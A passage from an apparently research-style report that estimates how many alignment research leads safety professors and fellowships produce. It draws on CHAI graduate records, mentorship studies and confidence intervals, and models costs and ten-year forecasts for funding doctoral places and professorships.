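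The figures do not show that prestigious universities make their students better researchers. These universities can choose from the strongest applicants, many of whom might have become professors anyway, and hiring committees may favour their graduates over equally good candidates from elsewhere. Wapman and colleagues warned against using their results to predict individual outcomes.

### Whether good supervisors train good supervisors

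A graduate who becomes a professor may supervise two students or thirty. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used records from the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom, to see whether productive supervisors' students became productive supervisors themselves. It focused on 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, because their records were the most complete.

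The number of students per mathematician varied widely, and a model with two groups fitted the data well. Mathematicians in one group trained 9.8 students on average, and those in the other trained 0.47. In the model, each person takes on another student with a fixed probability and otherwise stops for good. The averages imply a probability of about 90 per cent in the first group and 12 per cent in the second, so nearly nine in ten members of the second group never trained anyone. Both averages stayed roughly constant over the 60 years, although the proportion of people in each group changed with wars and funding.

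Malmgren and colleagues tested for a link between supervisors and their students by comparing the real family tree with 1,000 random versions. They made these by swapping students between supervisors, but only among students who had graduated in the same year, so each supervisor kept the same number of students with the same graduation years. They then made another 1,000 versions that also kept the time between each supervisor's graduation and the student's. A good decade for academic jobs therefore could not produce the result by itself.

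Among students whose supervisors trained at least ten people, those from the first third of the supervisor's career went on to train 29 per cent more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31 per cent fewer. Students of supervisors who trained fewer than three people trained 37 per cent more than expected, at every stage of the supervisor's career.

Malmgren and colleagues suggested that supervisors with few students may give each one more attention, and that very productive supervisors may give each student less as their careers go on. But ambitious students might instead seek out a rising professor early and avoid a famous one with a crowded group later. The data cannot separate these explanations. The number of students someone trains is also only a rough measure of success, although it rose with the number of papers published and was much higher among members of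 the US National Academy of Sciences.

Later research looked at top honours instead. *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, an article on the neuroscientist Rita Levi-Montalcini, summarises a study of biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Students whose supervisors later won a scientific prize were two to four times as likely as their peers to win prizes or reach the top of their field. Future prizewinners probably attract unusually good students, so this difference too reflects both selection and training.

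The results for mathematicians are mildly encouraging for new alignment professors. Malmgren and colleagues found that, among supervisors who eventually trained ten or more students, the students they took on early in their careers tended to build larger groups of their own than the students they took on later. Funding a new safety professor's first few students could therefore have an unusually large effect on later generations. But the evidence comes from pure mathematics several decades ago, the early-career advantage applied only to these prolific supervisors, and nobody can know whether a new professor will become one.

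## How many graduates of alignment groups come to lead research

The lead share is the fraction of a group's graduates who later lead alignment research. Measuring it requires taking a complete list of the graduates and looking up what each one does now, because faculty hiring figures leave out those who lead research without becoming professors. The most useful public list comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and four of the 14 graduates on it clearly lead alignment research.

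The list of graduates has to be complete because leads are easier to find than other graduates. Starting from well-known leads and asking where they trained would leave out the people who trained with them and went on to do something else.

### A test for who leads

A graduate counts as an alignment lead if public information shows that they are a professor with students, the named head of a research team, or the founder or research director of an organisation. The research they direct must also be mainly about alignment or safety, so a professor who leads research on computer vision does not count.

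Some people easily qualify as research leads. Jacob Steinhardt runs a research group at UC Berkeley and is chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit he co-founded to build tools for understanding AI systems, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Either role would qualify him, but he is counted once because the lead share is a share of people.

Job titles can mislead in both directions. Vael Gates is Head of Community at FAR AI, an alignment research non-profit, but the title doesn't suggest directing research. Rohin Shah is listed by the Center for Human-Compatible AI as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which would make him a contributor. He passes the test only because the centre's separate profile describes him as leading a team. The test probably misses other leads at companies who have no such profile.

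Jaime Fernández Fisac is harder to classify. He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018, worked at the self-driving car company Waymo and became an assistant professor at Princeton in July 2021. After five years there he presumably has students, so he is a research lead. Whether he is an alignment lead depends on what his group studies.

Much of Fisac's doctoral work was about robots that avoid collisions, which the Future of Life Institute wouldn't automatically count as existential safety research. But he hopes that designing safe robots around people will give insights into the long-term safety of AI. As a student, he also worked on a standard topic in alignment, a model in which a robot helps a person while learning what that person wants.

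*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) describes his work at Princeton as being about robots that plan their interactions with people. That is mainly robotics, so a strict count excludes him. A broad count includes him and Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford professor who works on safe interaction between people and robots. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to include either of them, so this report should give the share under both counts.

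### Graduates of the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The centre lists 15 former doctoral students, but its entries for two of them, Daniel Filan and Lawrence Chan, do not show that they finished. Excluding those two and adding Scott Emmons, a graduate whom the centre lists as an affiliate instead of an alumnus, gives 14 graduates. The list gives dates for 13 of them, who finished between 2017 and 2024. The median graduate finished five years ago.

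Four of the 14 pass the strict test:

- Adam Gleave is chief executive and co-founder of FAR AI, which Gleave describes as working to start and speed up new alignment research agendas.
- Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.
- Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT.
- Rohin Shah leads a safety team at Google DeepMind.

The strict lead share is therefore 29 per cent, or 43 per cent with Fisac and Sadigh included. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, the chief executive of Hortus AI, could be a seventh lead, but his entry describes his own research on the ethics and politics of machine learning and doesn't explain what the company does.

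Seven of the 14 appear to be working on alignment or safety: the four leads plus Gates, Emmons and Sam Toyer, who is on OpenAI's model safety team. Thanard Kurutach went to Cruise, a self-driving car company. The other six are hard to place from a short description. Olivia Watkins, for example, is a member of technical staff at OpenAI, which could mean almost any kind of research.

Graduates from the same period show how much can change after the first job. Five of the centre's students completed doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Russell reports six, but he includes Karthika Mohan, who was a postdoc with a doctorate from UCLA. Hadfield-Menell went straight to a professorship, Shah joined DeepMind as a research scientist, Gates and Gilbert took postdocs, and Kurutach joined Cruise. One of the five was a lead in their first job. About five years later two are, because Shah now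 heads a team. Gates and Gilbert have left their universities for senior posts elsewhere.

The list probably leaves people out. According to Russell, the centre had roughly 25 doctoral students in April 2022, but at most 19 of the people it now lists as its own current or former doctoral students could have been there then. Some of the missing six or so may have studied at the centre's branches in Michigan and Cornell, and others may have left without a degree. If the centre is more likely to keep the names of people who did well, the share is too high.

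The list is also updated slowly. It still shows seven students who started in 2019 or 2020 as current, although a student who took the typical 5.7 years would have finished by now. If all seven have graduated and none yet leads research, the strict share falls from 4 in 14 to 4 in 21, or 19 per cent. If the six missing students also graduated and none of them leads research, it falls to 4 in 27, or 15 per cent. On these pessimistic assumptions, counting the 13 extra graduates roughly halves the share.

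Filan and Chan are missing from the count for a different reason. Both had years of doctoral training but haven't graduated, so they don't belong in a share of graduates. Both now work in the field, Filan as a research manager at MATS and Chan at METR, which tests the abilities of AI models.

### Steinhardt's students and two fellowships

Much less information is available about Steinhardt's students. Open Philanthropy's announcement of its 2020 fellows names two of them, Hendrycks and Frances Ding, each with a second supervisor. Hendrycks passes the test. But a fellowship committee picked these two from hundreds of applicants, so we can't treat them as typical of everyone who trained in the group. To calculate the share of the group's graduates who became leads, we would need the names of all of them.

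The fellowship lists have the opposite problem, because they give nearly all the names but few later careers. When Open Philanthropy announced each class of its AI Fellowship, it described what the fellows were studying at the time. The five classes had either 40 or 41 members in total, because Open Philanthropy lists four fellows for 2021 and Good Ventures lists five.

Other sources show what five of them did next. Gleave, Hendrycks and Zhijing Jin lead alignment research, and Smitha Milli is a research scientist at Meta. The fifth, Chris Maddison, was an Oxford student in Open Philanthropy's 2018 class of fellows. By 2020 he was co-supervising a doctoral student at Toronto who had just won the same fellowship. That makes him a research lead, but he isn't clearly an alignment lead because his main interest was methods for inference and optimisation.

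Three of those five lead alignment research, but 60 per cent would be meaningless as an estimate of the share of fellows who become research leads, since the five are easy to trace partly because they lead something. The share is at least three in 40. It could rise, because the centre lists three more fellows as current doctoral students and the careers of at least 32 others are unknown.

The Buterin fellowship's class of 2022 had eight members, at least two of whom now count as research leads. The Future of Life Institute lists one, Jin, as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and credits her laboratory with 11 papers on AI safety. The other, Stephen Casper, is now an assistant professor at Harvard, though the institute lists no new post for him. He counts as a lead even if he has not yet recruited doctoral students, because he has led other researchers at MATS. Two more members,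 Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, were still on the centre's list of doctoral students, and the current posts of the other four are unknown.

The table gives what can be established for each list. "At least" means that the true number could be higher.

| List | Graduated | Years since | Still in alignment | Leading alignment research | Employers of known graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 14 | 2 to 9, one unknown | 7 clearly, 6 unclear | 4 strict, 6 broad | 7 technology companies, 3 universities, 3 non-profits, Hortus AI |
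| Steinhardt's group | At least 1 | 4 for Hendrycks | At least 1 | At least 1 | 1 non-profit |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 40 or 41 fellows | At least 5 | Mostly unknown | At least 3 | At least 3 | 2 universities, 2 non-profits, 1 company |
| Buterin class of 2022, 8 fellows | At least 2 | Under 2 for Casper | At least 2 | At least 2 | 2 universities |

The strict column counts six different people, though its entries add up to ten, because Hendrycks is on three of the lists and Gleave and Jin are on two each. The four lists are also not independent evidence, because Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute shared the cost of five fellows in 2022, and the centre trained several Open Philanthropy fellows.

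Funders could fill most of the gaps cheaply. A fellowship could ask its former fellows once a year what their job is, what they mainly research and how many people they direct. The survey would need replies from nearly everyone, because people with impressive jobs are probably more willing to answer.

### How little a short list proves

Even a perfect record of what 20 graduates went on to do is weak evidence of how many of the next 20 will lead alignment research. Suppose six of the first 20 do. That is 30 per cent, but by chance the number could easily have been four or eight.

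A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying shares that fit the data reasonably well. For small groups the Wilson interval works better than the usual textbook formula. With p as the observed share, n as the number of graduates and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For six leads in 20, this gives (0.396 ± 0.223) ÷ 1.192, or about 15 to 52 per cent. Someone planning to fund 100 doctoral places could therefore expect anywhere from about 15 to 52 leads.

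The intervals for the real counts are even wider.

| Count | Share | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Centre's graduates, strict test | 4 of 14 | 12 to 55 per cent |
| Centre's graduates, broad test | 6 of 14 | 21 to 67 per cent |
| Centre's graduates from mid-2020 to 2021 | 2 of 5 | 12 to 77 per cent |

These intervals account only for chance, not for missing names or disagreement about who works on alignment. They also assume that graduates' careers are independent, but one person's career can change another's. For example, Gates works at the organisation that Gleave co-founded. If graduates tend to follow each other into the same organisations, outcomes will vary more from group to group than the formula assumes.

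Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points on either side of 30 per cent would require a sample of about 81 graduates. Ten established safety professors, each graduating about one student a year, would need more than eight years to produce that many. Pooling several groups is quicker but gives an average that may not describe any one of them.

### Why recent graduates lower the count

A graduate who finished last year has had little time to become a lead. Neither of the two graduates who left the Berkeley centre in 2024 passes the strict test, but both might in a few years. Fisac became a professor three years after his doctorate, so he would not have passed even the broad test in 2019.

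This matters most when a field is growing quickly. If the number of new graduates doubles every three years, about half of all graduates finished in the past three years. Suppose that 30 per cent of graduates become leads, but almost none in their first three years. A count of the whole list would put the share at only about 15 per cent.

One solution is to count only people who finished at least five years ago. Seven of the centre's graduates did, and two of them (29 per cent) pass the strict test. The share is the same for the whole list, so recent graduates do not seem to be lowering this figure. This is because Hendrycks and Gleave, who finished in 2022 and 2023, became leads quickly by running new organisations.

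Dropping recent graduates wastes information, though, and a method from medical statistics avoids this. It works out the chance of becoming a lead separately for each period after the doctorate, using everyone who has been observed for that long. Suppose 20 people graduated at least two years ago, and two of them became leads within two years. Of the other 18, 12 have reached five years, and three of those 12 became leads between the second and fifth years. Then

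share leading within five years = 1 − (18 ÷ 20) × (9 ÷ 12) = 32.5 per cent

If none of the six more recent graduates leads yet, the raw count is five in 20, or 25 per cent. The method requires the date each person became a lead, but most alumni pages show only the current post. The method also counts anyone who has ever led, so people who have stopped leading or left alignment have to be removed to get the share still leading at five years.

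### Training or selection

Even an accurate figure for the share of graduates who become research leads wouldn't show how many did so because of their doctorate, since alignment groups and fellowships choose people who already look likely to lead.

From 2018 to 2021, Open Philanthropy chose fewer than 3 per cent of applicants for its fellowship, partly for academic excellence and careful reasoning. Some fellows had notable achievements before they received any money. Noam Brown had created Libratus, the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker. Maddison had been a founding member of the team behind the Go program AlphaGo. According to Open Philanthropy's 2019 announcement, Aidan Gomez was already leading a research group that mentored others. Gleave was in the fifth year of his doctorate when he won the fellowship, so it can explain very little of his later career.

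At least three of the doctoral students on the Berkeley centre's list, Jenner, Treutlein and Michelle Li, had also been interns there before they were admitted. An internship lets a professor see how someone chooses and carries out a project, which is a much better guide to research ability than grades.

It isn't clear that the centre did most of the training of its earliest graduates. It opened in 2016, and five of the 14 had started their doctorates before then. Sadigh, for example, started in 2012 and finished in 2017. Some leads never trained in an alignment group. Owain Evans, who leads a safety research group in Berkeley, did his doctorate at MIT, and Steinhardt did his at Stanford under Percy Liang.

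Suppose 30 per cent of an alignment group's graduates become alignment leads, and 20 per cent of equally promising people would have done so by another route. Of every ten graduates, three become leads, but about two would have done so anyway, so the group has added only one. A funder who credited the group with all three would overestimate its effect threefold.

The ideal way to find the 20 per cent would be a lottery. A professor with two places and four equally good applicants could draw names, and a researcher could follow all four for ten years. Few professors would choose students this way, because they work with each student for years. A lottery among the last few applicants on a shortlist is more realistic.

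People who turn down a doctoral offer are another useful comparison, because a department judged them good enough to admit. But most of them probably went to other doctoral programmes, so comparing them with those who accepted would test one research group against another. Testing the doctorate itself requires a comparison with those who took a job instead. They may have wanted different careers from the start, and a few may have had unusually good job offers.

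If a grant falls through and a professor can't admit anyone that year, strong applicants are turned away for reasons unrelated to their ability. Comparing them with applicants admitted in the years before and after would remove much of the selection bias. Each professor would supply only one or two such people, so a study would need many groups.

Following applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship would be easier, but many of them were already doctoral students, so the comparison would mostly show what the fellowship added to the doctorate.

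All these comparisons need more people than alignment currently has. A study would need about 118 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between lead shares of 30 and 15 per cent. With 40 in each, roughly the number of Open Philanthropy fellows, it could reliably detect only a much larger gap, such as 42 against 15 per cent. If a study that small found no difference, training could still have an effect.

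The comparison should count only leads in alignment. If a very able student who would have become a professor of robotics changes topic because a safety professor has a place, alignment gains a lead. A group can be valuable for this reason even if it teaches no better than its neighbours. Shah, however, became convinced that safety mattered before he joined the centre, so his change of topic was at least partly his own decision.

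An extra funded place at a good group goes to the next applicant on its list, because the group has already admitted its favourites. If professors can judge potential at all, that applicant is somewhat less likely to become a research lead than the students already there, so the share of past graduates who became leads will overestimate the applicant's chances. The difference may be small at a group that turns away dozens of excellent applicants, and larger at one that already struggles to fill its places.

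### Whether early graduates had an advantage

Three of the seven graduates who left the Berkeley centre by 2021 are now professors, at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, but none of the six who left between 2022 and 2024 is. This is only weak evidence that professorships have become harder to get, because the numbers are small. If the three professors were distributed at random among these 13 graduates, all three would fall in the earlier group about one time in eight. The later graduates have also had less time to become professors, and four of the six work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, so they may have preferred company jobs. Jin and Casper have become assistant professors more recently, which shows that it is still possible.

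Slower growth is a better reason to expect later graduates to find it harder to become leads, because it leaves fewer openings for team heads, just as it does for professors. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, grows by 30 per cent a year and needs one lead for every six people. It needs five new leads a year, so if eight people graduate annually, there are posts for more than half of them. Some years later the field has 300 researchers but is growing by only 10 per cent a year. It still needs five new leads a year, plus replacements for those who leave. If 24 people now graduate annually, only about one in five can fill a new post.

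Posts outside universities are more flexible than professorships, because a graduate with a good idea can raise money and start an organisation, as Gleave and Hendrycks did. But a new organisation needs funders, people who want to join, and an agenda that existing organisations have not taken up. These get harder to find as the field becomes more crowded. Rapid growth could delay this for years, and a fall in funding could bring it forward.

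Early students may also have differed in temperament from current ones. Someone who chose alignment in 2016, when few professors took it seriously, had to be unusually independent. Students who choose it now can follow a well-known path to fellowships and company jobs. Many of them will be excellent researchers, but a smaller proportion may want to start something of their own.

A forecast can reasonably assume that 20 per cent of a safety professor's graduates lead alignment research five years after the doctorate. This is lower than the centre's 29 per cent because the centre's list probably omits some graduates and its early students may have had an advantage. It is not lower still because some leads at companies go unrecognised. The evidence is thin, so 10 per cent and 40 per cent are both plausible. These figures do not separate graduates who became leads because of the doctorate from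 those who would have led anyway.

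## What a given number of safety professors could yield in ten years

Fifty established safety professors would train roughly 65 future alignment leads in ten years, on middling assumptions. Fifty professors appointed today would train about 23, because most of the decade would pass before their first students graduated. Both estimates multiply the steps between a professor and a lead:

leads = professors × graduates per professor per year × productive years × share staying in alignment × share of those who lead

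A productive year is one in which a professor's students graduate at the normal rate. An established professor has ten productive years in a decade. A professor appointed today has 3.5 if they admit their first student after one year and their students take 5.5 years to graduate (10 − 1 − 5.5 = 3.5). The table gives three values for each of the other inputs.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
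| Graduates per professor per year | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Share staying in alignment | 40 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Share of those who lead | 25 per cent | 40 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Lead share (the two shares multiplied) | 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |

The graduation rates have the firmest basis. The low rate is the Computing Research Association's figure for the median computing programme in 2025. The middle rate is calculated for a professor with four students, the average in computing, and the high rate for a professor with six. Six students is a fair expectation for one established professor, but any group of 50 will include some who are between grants, on leave or close to retirement.

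The share of graduates who stay in alignment and the share of those who lead are both partly guesses. Of the 14 graduates of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, seven clearly work on alignment or safety, and four of those seven lead. Another six are hard to place. If all six also work on alignment, the share who stay rises from 50 to 93 per cent, but the share of those who lead falls from 57 to 31 per cent. Multiplying the two gives the share of all graduates who lead, which is 29 per cent either way and so is better known than either share alone. The middle values multiply to the 20 per cent estimated earlier. The low values are a guess and multiply to 10 per cent.

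The high estimate for the share of graduates who stay in AI safety comes from short research fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring and training, reports that 80 per cent of those who took part in MATS before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. The reviewer thought the share across all fellowships was unlikely to be much higher and could well be lower. Doctoral graduates probably stay less often than MATS alumni, who applied to a programme specifically on safety and had less time to change their minds.

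Ten per cent of the same alumni founded an AI safety organisation. That matches the low lead share, but some founders do not direct research, and many leads head a team at a company without having founded anything.

### Fifty professors

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates from established groups | 225 | 324 | 486 |
| Leads from established groups | 23 | 65 | 195 |
| Graduates from new groups | 79 | 114 | 170 |
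| Leads from new groups | 8 | 23 | 68 |

The middle case for established groups is 50 × 0.65 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 65. The table uses unrounded graduation rates. The low and high cases are extreme, since the first requires every input to be low and the second requires every input to be high.

These totals count everyone who graduates within the decade and eventually leads, even if they take up a lead role after the decade ends. If the chance of leading rises steadily from zero at graduation to 20 per cent after five years, about 49 of the 65 leads would be in post at the end of year ten. New professors' students would have graduated only 1.75 years before then on average, so about eight of their 23 leads would be in post. The steady rise is a guess, and Hendrycks and Gleave both led organisations sooner than it implies.

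Most students who will graduate from established groups in the next 5.5 years have already started, so a funder who acts today can change the number of graduates mainly in the last 4.5 years of the decade. The 65 leads are what existing groups would produce if they continue as they are, so they should not be credited to a new grant.

A machine learning professor who switches to alignment falls between the two cases. If some second-year students switch as well, the first of them could graduate after about four years, which leaves six years of graduations. Fifty such professors could produce up to 195 graduates and 39 leads. The real numbers would be lower, because some current students would prefer to finish the research they had started.

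The formula assumes that all the professors stay. Computing departments lose about 4.5 per cent of their tenure-track professors a year, not counting moves to other universities. If safety professors leave at that rate and nobody replaces them, 50 established professors average 8.1 productive years each instead of ten, and the middle case falls from 65 leads to 52. Safety professors may leave at a higher rate, since AI companies are keen to hire them.

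### From 25 professors to 200

The number of leads grows in proportion to the number of professors, if the other inputs stay the same. The table also shows the yearly cost of four student places per professor, at the $126,000 a place estimated earlier for MIT.

| Professors | Leads from established groups: low, middle, high | Leads from new groups: low, middle, high | Yearly cost of places |
|---|---|---|---|
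| 25 | 11, 32, 97 | 4, 11, 34 | $12.6 million |
| 100 | 45, 130, 389 | 16, 45, 136 | $50.4 million |
| 200 | 90, 259, 778 | 32, 91, 272 | $100.8 million |

With 200 professors, the share of students who become research leads would probably fall, because there would be 800 student places to fill, many of them with applicants whom today's groups turn away.

There may also be too few posts for so many leads. Suppose technical safety research employs 600 people and needs one lead for every six people. If it grows by 20 per cent a year, it will employ about 3,700 people after ten years and need about 520 more leads, besides replacements for those who leave. The 259 leads in the middle case for 200 professors would easily find posts. If the field grows by only 10 per cent a year, it will need about 160 more leads, and many of the 259 would become contributors or leave. The number of posts would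 then be the limit, and more professors would add very few leads.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a good current supply of junior researchers but a shortage of experienced ones who could mentor them. It estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish short fellowships in 2026. If each of the 65 leads trained by 50 established professors directed six people, they could direct 390 in total, less than a fifth of that year's fellows.

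### How many safety professors there are

The formula needs a number of professors, but nobody seems to have published a count of those who meet the strict definition. Two lists cover a broader group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* has 64 faculty members. Professors apply to join, and one attraction is funding for students and postdocs who work on existential safety. 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* lists 58 people, including 11 under interpretability, 13 under truthful and honest AI, and 17 under a mixed category.

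Nineteen people are on both lists, so together the lists contain 103 different people, many of whom are not safety professors in the strict sense. The institute's list includes a visiting law professor, a lecturer at an astronomical observatory and a research group leader. The 80,000 Hours list includes Tom Griffiths and someone at the Allen Institute for AI, which is not a university.

Ecologists estimate animal populations from two overlapping samples, and the same method gives a rough idea of how many people both lists missed. If 80,000 Hours had drawn its 58 names at random from everyone eligible, the fraction who were also on the institute's list would show how much of the whole population that list covers. The fraction is 19 ÷ 58, or about a third, so the population would be

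64 × 58 ÷ 19 = 195

The lists are not random samples. Well-known professors are more likely to be on both, which lowers the estimate, but the lists also use different criteria, which raises it. About 200 academics plausibly have some interest in supervising safety research, but the number whose groups work mainly on alignment must be much smaller. Fifty is a guess between the 19 people on both lists and the 103 on at least one.

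The institute's list also suggests that many safety professors are early in their careers. Twenty-eight of its 64 members (44 per cent) are assistant professors, compared with a third in computing as a whole, although some of the titles may be out of date. If assistant professors have been in post for an average of three years, they have 6.5 productive years in the coming decade. Fifty professors with the same share of assistant professors would average 8.5 productive years each and produce about 55 leads, which is probably a better estimate for today's professors than 65.

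### Comparing the estimate with published research

Growth in published papers gives a separate check. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers accepted at mainstream AI venues and three AI ethics venues. It found 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Growth was fastest between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580.

New professors cannot have produced much of this growth by graduating students, since five years is shorter than a typical American doctorate. Established researchers must have switched to safety, students in existing groups must have chosen it, and companies must have published more. If professors can switch this quickly, the number of safety professors could also rise much faster than universities create posts. But writing one safety paper is a much smaller commitment than reorganising a group around alignment,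 so the number of safety professors has probably grown far less than the number of papers.

The papers also allow a rough estimate of doctoral output. The 109 departments that reported to the Computing Research Association awarded 2,198 doctorates in 2025, and AI and machine learning was the largest area. If a third of the degrees were in that area, which is a guess, and 6.4 per cent of those were on safety, that would be about 47 a year. But students who graduated in 2025 mostly chose their topics a few years earlier, so the 2023 share of 1.5 per cent may be a better basis, and it gives an estimate of 11.

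Fifty established professors would produce 32 graduates a year in the middle case, between the two figures. The agreement is loose, because paper authors are not all doctoral students, many work outside North America, and a broad definition of safety covers topics that an alignment professor might not. Still, today's professors are unlikely to be producing several hundred alignment doctorates a year, because that would require safety to have a far larger share of the field than it has.

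No other forecast of alignment doctorates seems to exist. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gathered about three years of posts and documents on the field's hiring needs and found no systematic data on whether the field has a shortage of leaders and founders.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case for 50 established professors, 65 leads, and changes one input at a time.

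| Input changed | Leads at the low value | Leads at the high value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead share, 10 or 40 per cent | 32 | 130 | 4.0 |
| Productive years, 3.5 or 10 | 23 | 65 | 2.9 |
| Graduates per professor per year, 0.45 or 0.97 | 45 | 97 | 2.2 |
| Time to degree, 7 or 4.5 years | 52 | 77 | 1.5 |
| Completion rate, 64 or 90 per cent | 60 | 70 | 1.2 |

The share of graduates who become research leads affects the forecast most, but it has the weakest evidence, a list of 14 people. Completion rates and time to degree matter less, and national surveys measure them much better. Tracing former students' careers would therefore improve the forecast more than a careful study of graduation rates.

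Half of the effect of the lead share comes from how many graduates stay in alignment, since raising the share who stay from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the number of leads if the same proportion of them become leads. That proportion might fall, because a graduate who was about to join a product team and stays only for a higher salary may be less interested in setting an alignment agenda than those who would have stayed anyway. Doubling the number who stay would then less than double the number of leads.

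The full range of 23 to 195 leads exaggerates the uncertainty, because the graduation rate and the lead share are unlikely to be at their worst or best together. If the two errors are independent, we can combine them on a logarithmic scale. The high graduation rate is 1.5 times the middle one and the high lead share is twice the middle one, so the combined factor is

e^√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)²) = 2.2

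The low values give almost the same factor. Dividing and multiplying 65 by it gives a range of about 30 to 145 leads. The errors may not be independent, because a professor with a very large group may give each student less practice in choosing questions. A high graduation rate would then tend to go with a low lead share, and the true range would be narrower.

The number of leads one professor produces depends heavily on chance, which mostly averages out across 50 professors. If 20 per cent of graduates become leads, an established professor with 6.5 graduates in a decade has a 23 per cent chance (0.8^6.5) of producing none, even if nothing goes wrong. For a new professor with 2.3 graduates, the chance is about 60 per cent. It would therefore be a mistake to judge a professor by whether any of their first few students became a lead.

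### One more place or one more professor

The table compares three ways to expand an existing group with four students: an extra funded place, an extra professor and a higher completion rate. It shows each change once it has had its full effect. It assumes that a professor costs $300,000 a year in salary, benefits, overhead and a share of start-up money. This figure is a guess, and the cost could be much higher at a leading university.

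| Change | Extra graduates per decade | Extra leads per decade | Cost per extra graduate | Cost per extra lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more place in an existing group | 1.6 | 0.32 | $777,000 | $3.9 million |
| One more professor with four places | 6.5 | 1.3 | $1.24 million | $6.2 million |
| Completion of 90 per cent instead of 75 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Depends on how | Depends on how |

Adding a student under an existing professor costs less than adding one under a new professor, because the university already pays the existing one. Funding two more places for each of 50 professors with four students would cost $12.6 million a year and eventually add 16 graduates a year. Appointing 25 more professors with four students each would add the same number of graduates for $20.1 million. But extra places are the better choice only while existing professors have time to supervise, and under the earlier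 time budget they can each supervise up to five or six students.

Both options look worse over the first ten years. An extra place that opens today produces about one graduate in that time:

0.75 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25²) = 0.98

The one graduate expected from the place is usually the student who starts now. That student has a 0.25 probability of leaving after two years, but a replacement can still finish in time, as can a second replacement who starts in year four. The place costs $1.26 million over the decade, or $1.28 million per graduate, although another student will probably be several years into the degree when the decade ends.

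A new professor whose group grows to four students costs $3 million over the first decade, plus about $3.2 million for 26 student-years. The group produces 2.3 graduates in that time, at a cost of about $2.75 million per graduate and $14 million per eventual lead. A funder who needs leads soon should therefore fill existing groups first and treat a new chair as an investment in the following decade.

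Raising the completion rate would add few graduates, but it could still be good value. Producing an extra half a graduate per decade by funding more places would cost about $390,000, or roughly $9,800 a year for each student in a group of four. After overhead, that would pay for a stipend increase of about $6,100 a year. If this increase raised completion from 75 to 90 per cent, it would cost about the same per graduate as extra places. If it persuaded fewer students to stay, it would be worse value unless it also attracted better applicants. Keeping students who would otherwise have left for a safety team may not increase the number of research leads.

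Britain looks much cheaper. A British home student costs about $37,000 a year and receives four years of funding. At the same completion rate, and including the money spent on students who leave, that comes to about $173,000 per graduate and $870,000 per lead, less than a quarter of the American figure for an extra place. The British figures do not cover the full cost of a place, and nobody has shown that British graduates become leads at the same rate. Even if only half as many did, the cost per lead would be less than half the American one.

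All the cost-per-lead figures count people who would have become leads without the doctorate. In the earlier example, where two of every three leads would have become leads anyway, extra American places would cost $11.7 million per additional lead.

### Whether universities can appoint more professors

Moving from 50 to 200 safety professors would take 150 more people, about half the number of assistant professors that computing departments appointed in 2025. If departments hired them over five years, they would fill about one new post in ten, a large share for a single topic. Departments expect to have 18.7 per cent more assistant professors within two years, according to the Computing Research Association. They may not achieve this growth, and the number of assistant professors fell in the latest year.

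CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, studied the shortage of AI teachers at American universities and found little evidence that departures to industry had distorted the academic job market. Many doctoral students still wanted academic careers, and about as many graduates entered academia each year as before. Universities had not created enough posts to meet student demand for AI, possibly because of tight budgets. The study covered AI in general and predates the most recent growth in company research. If alignment is also short of posts rather than suitable candidates, a donor could increase the number of supervisors by paying for posts.

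Hiring an established professor may avoid the several-year delay before a new group produces graduates, but senior posts were harder to fill in 2025. Departments filled 26 of 46 associate professorships (57 per cent) and 31 of 43 full professorships (72 per cent), compared with 78 per cent of assistant professorships. A safety professor who moves between universities adds nobody to the field unless the old department appoints another safety professor or the new one offers more places. A senior researcher hired from a company does add a supervisor, but starts without students and so has the same 3.5 productive years as any other new professor.

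### Why the second generation hardly counts

Some graduates will become safety professors and train students of their own. Over a long enough period, those students could matter more than the first generation, but within ten years they add almost nothing. The table shows the timeline for a professor appointed today whose first student graduates on schedule, spends two years as a postdoc and then becomes a professor.

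| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| The professor starts | 0 |
| The first student starts | 1 |
| That student graduates | 6.5 |
| The graduate finishes a postdoc and becomes a professor | 8.5 |
| The new professor's first student starts | 9.5 |
| That student graduates | 15 |

Even with shortcuts, the second generation of students would graduate after the ten years are over. Some people become professors straight after the doctorate, which saves two years. If both professors also recruit students before they arrive, that saves two more, and the second-generation student graduates in year 11. Only a shorter degree could bring this forward, because two doctorates of 5.5 years take 11 years by themselves. With British doctorates of 4.5 years and the usual delays, the second generation would first graduate in year 13.

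Established professors have a head start, because some of their students are graduating now. A student who graduates today could have a first graduate of their own in 8.5 years, which leaves 1.5 years of the decade. In the middle case, 50 established professors produce 32 graduates a year. If one in nine becomes a safety professor, which is the rate for computing as a whole, there are 3.6 new professors a year. Those who graduate today contribute for 1.5 years, those who graduate in 1.5 years contribute nothing, and the average between them is half of 1.5. Their own students therefore add

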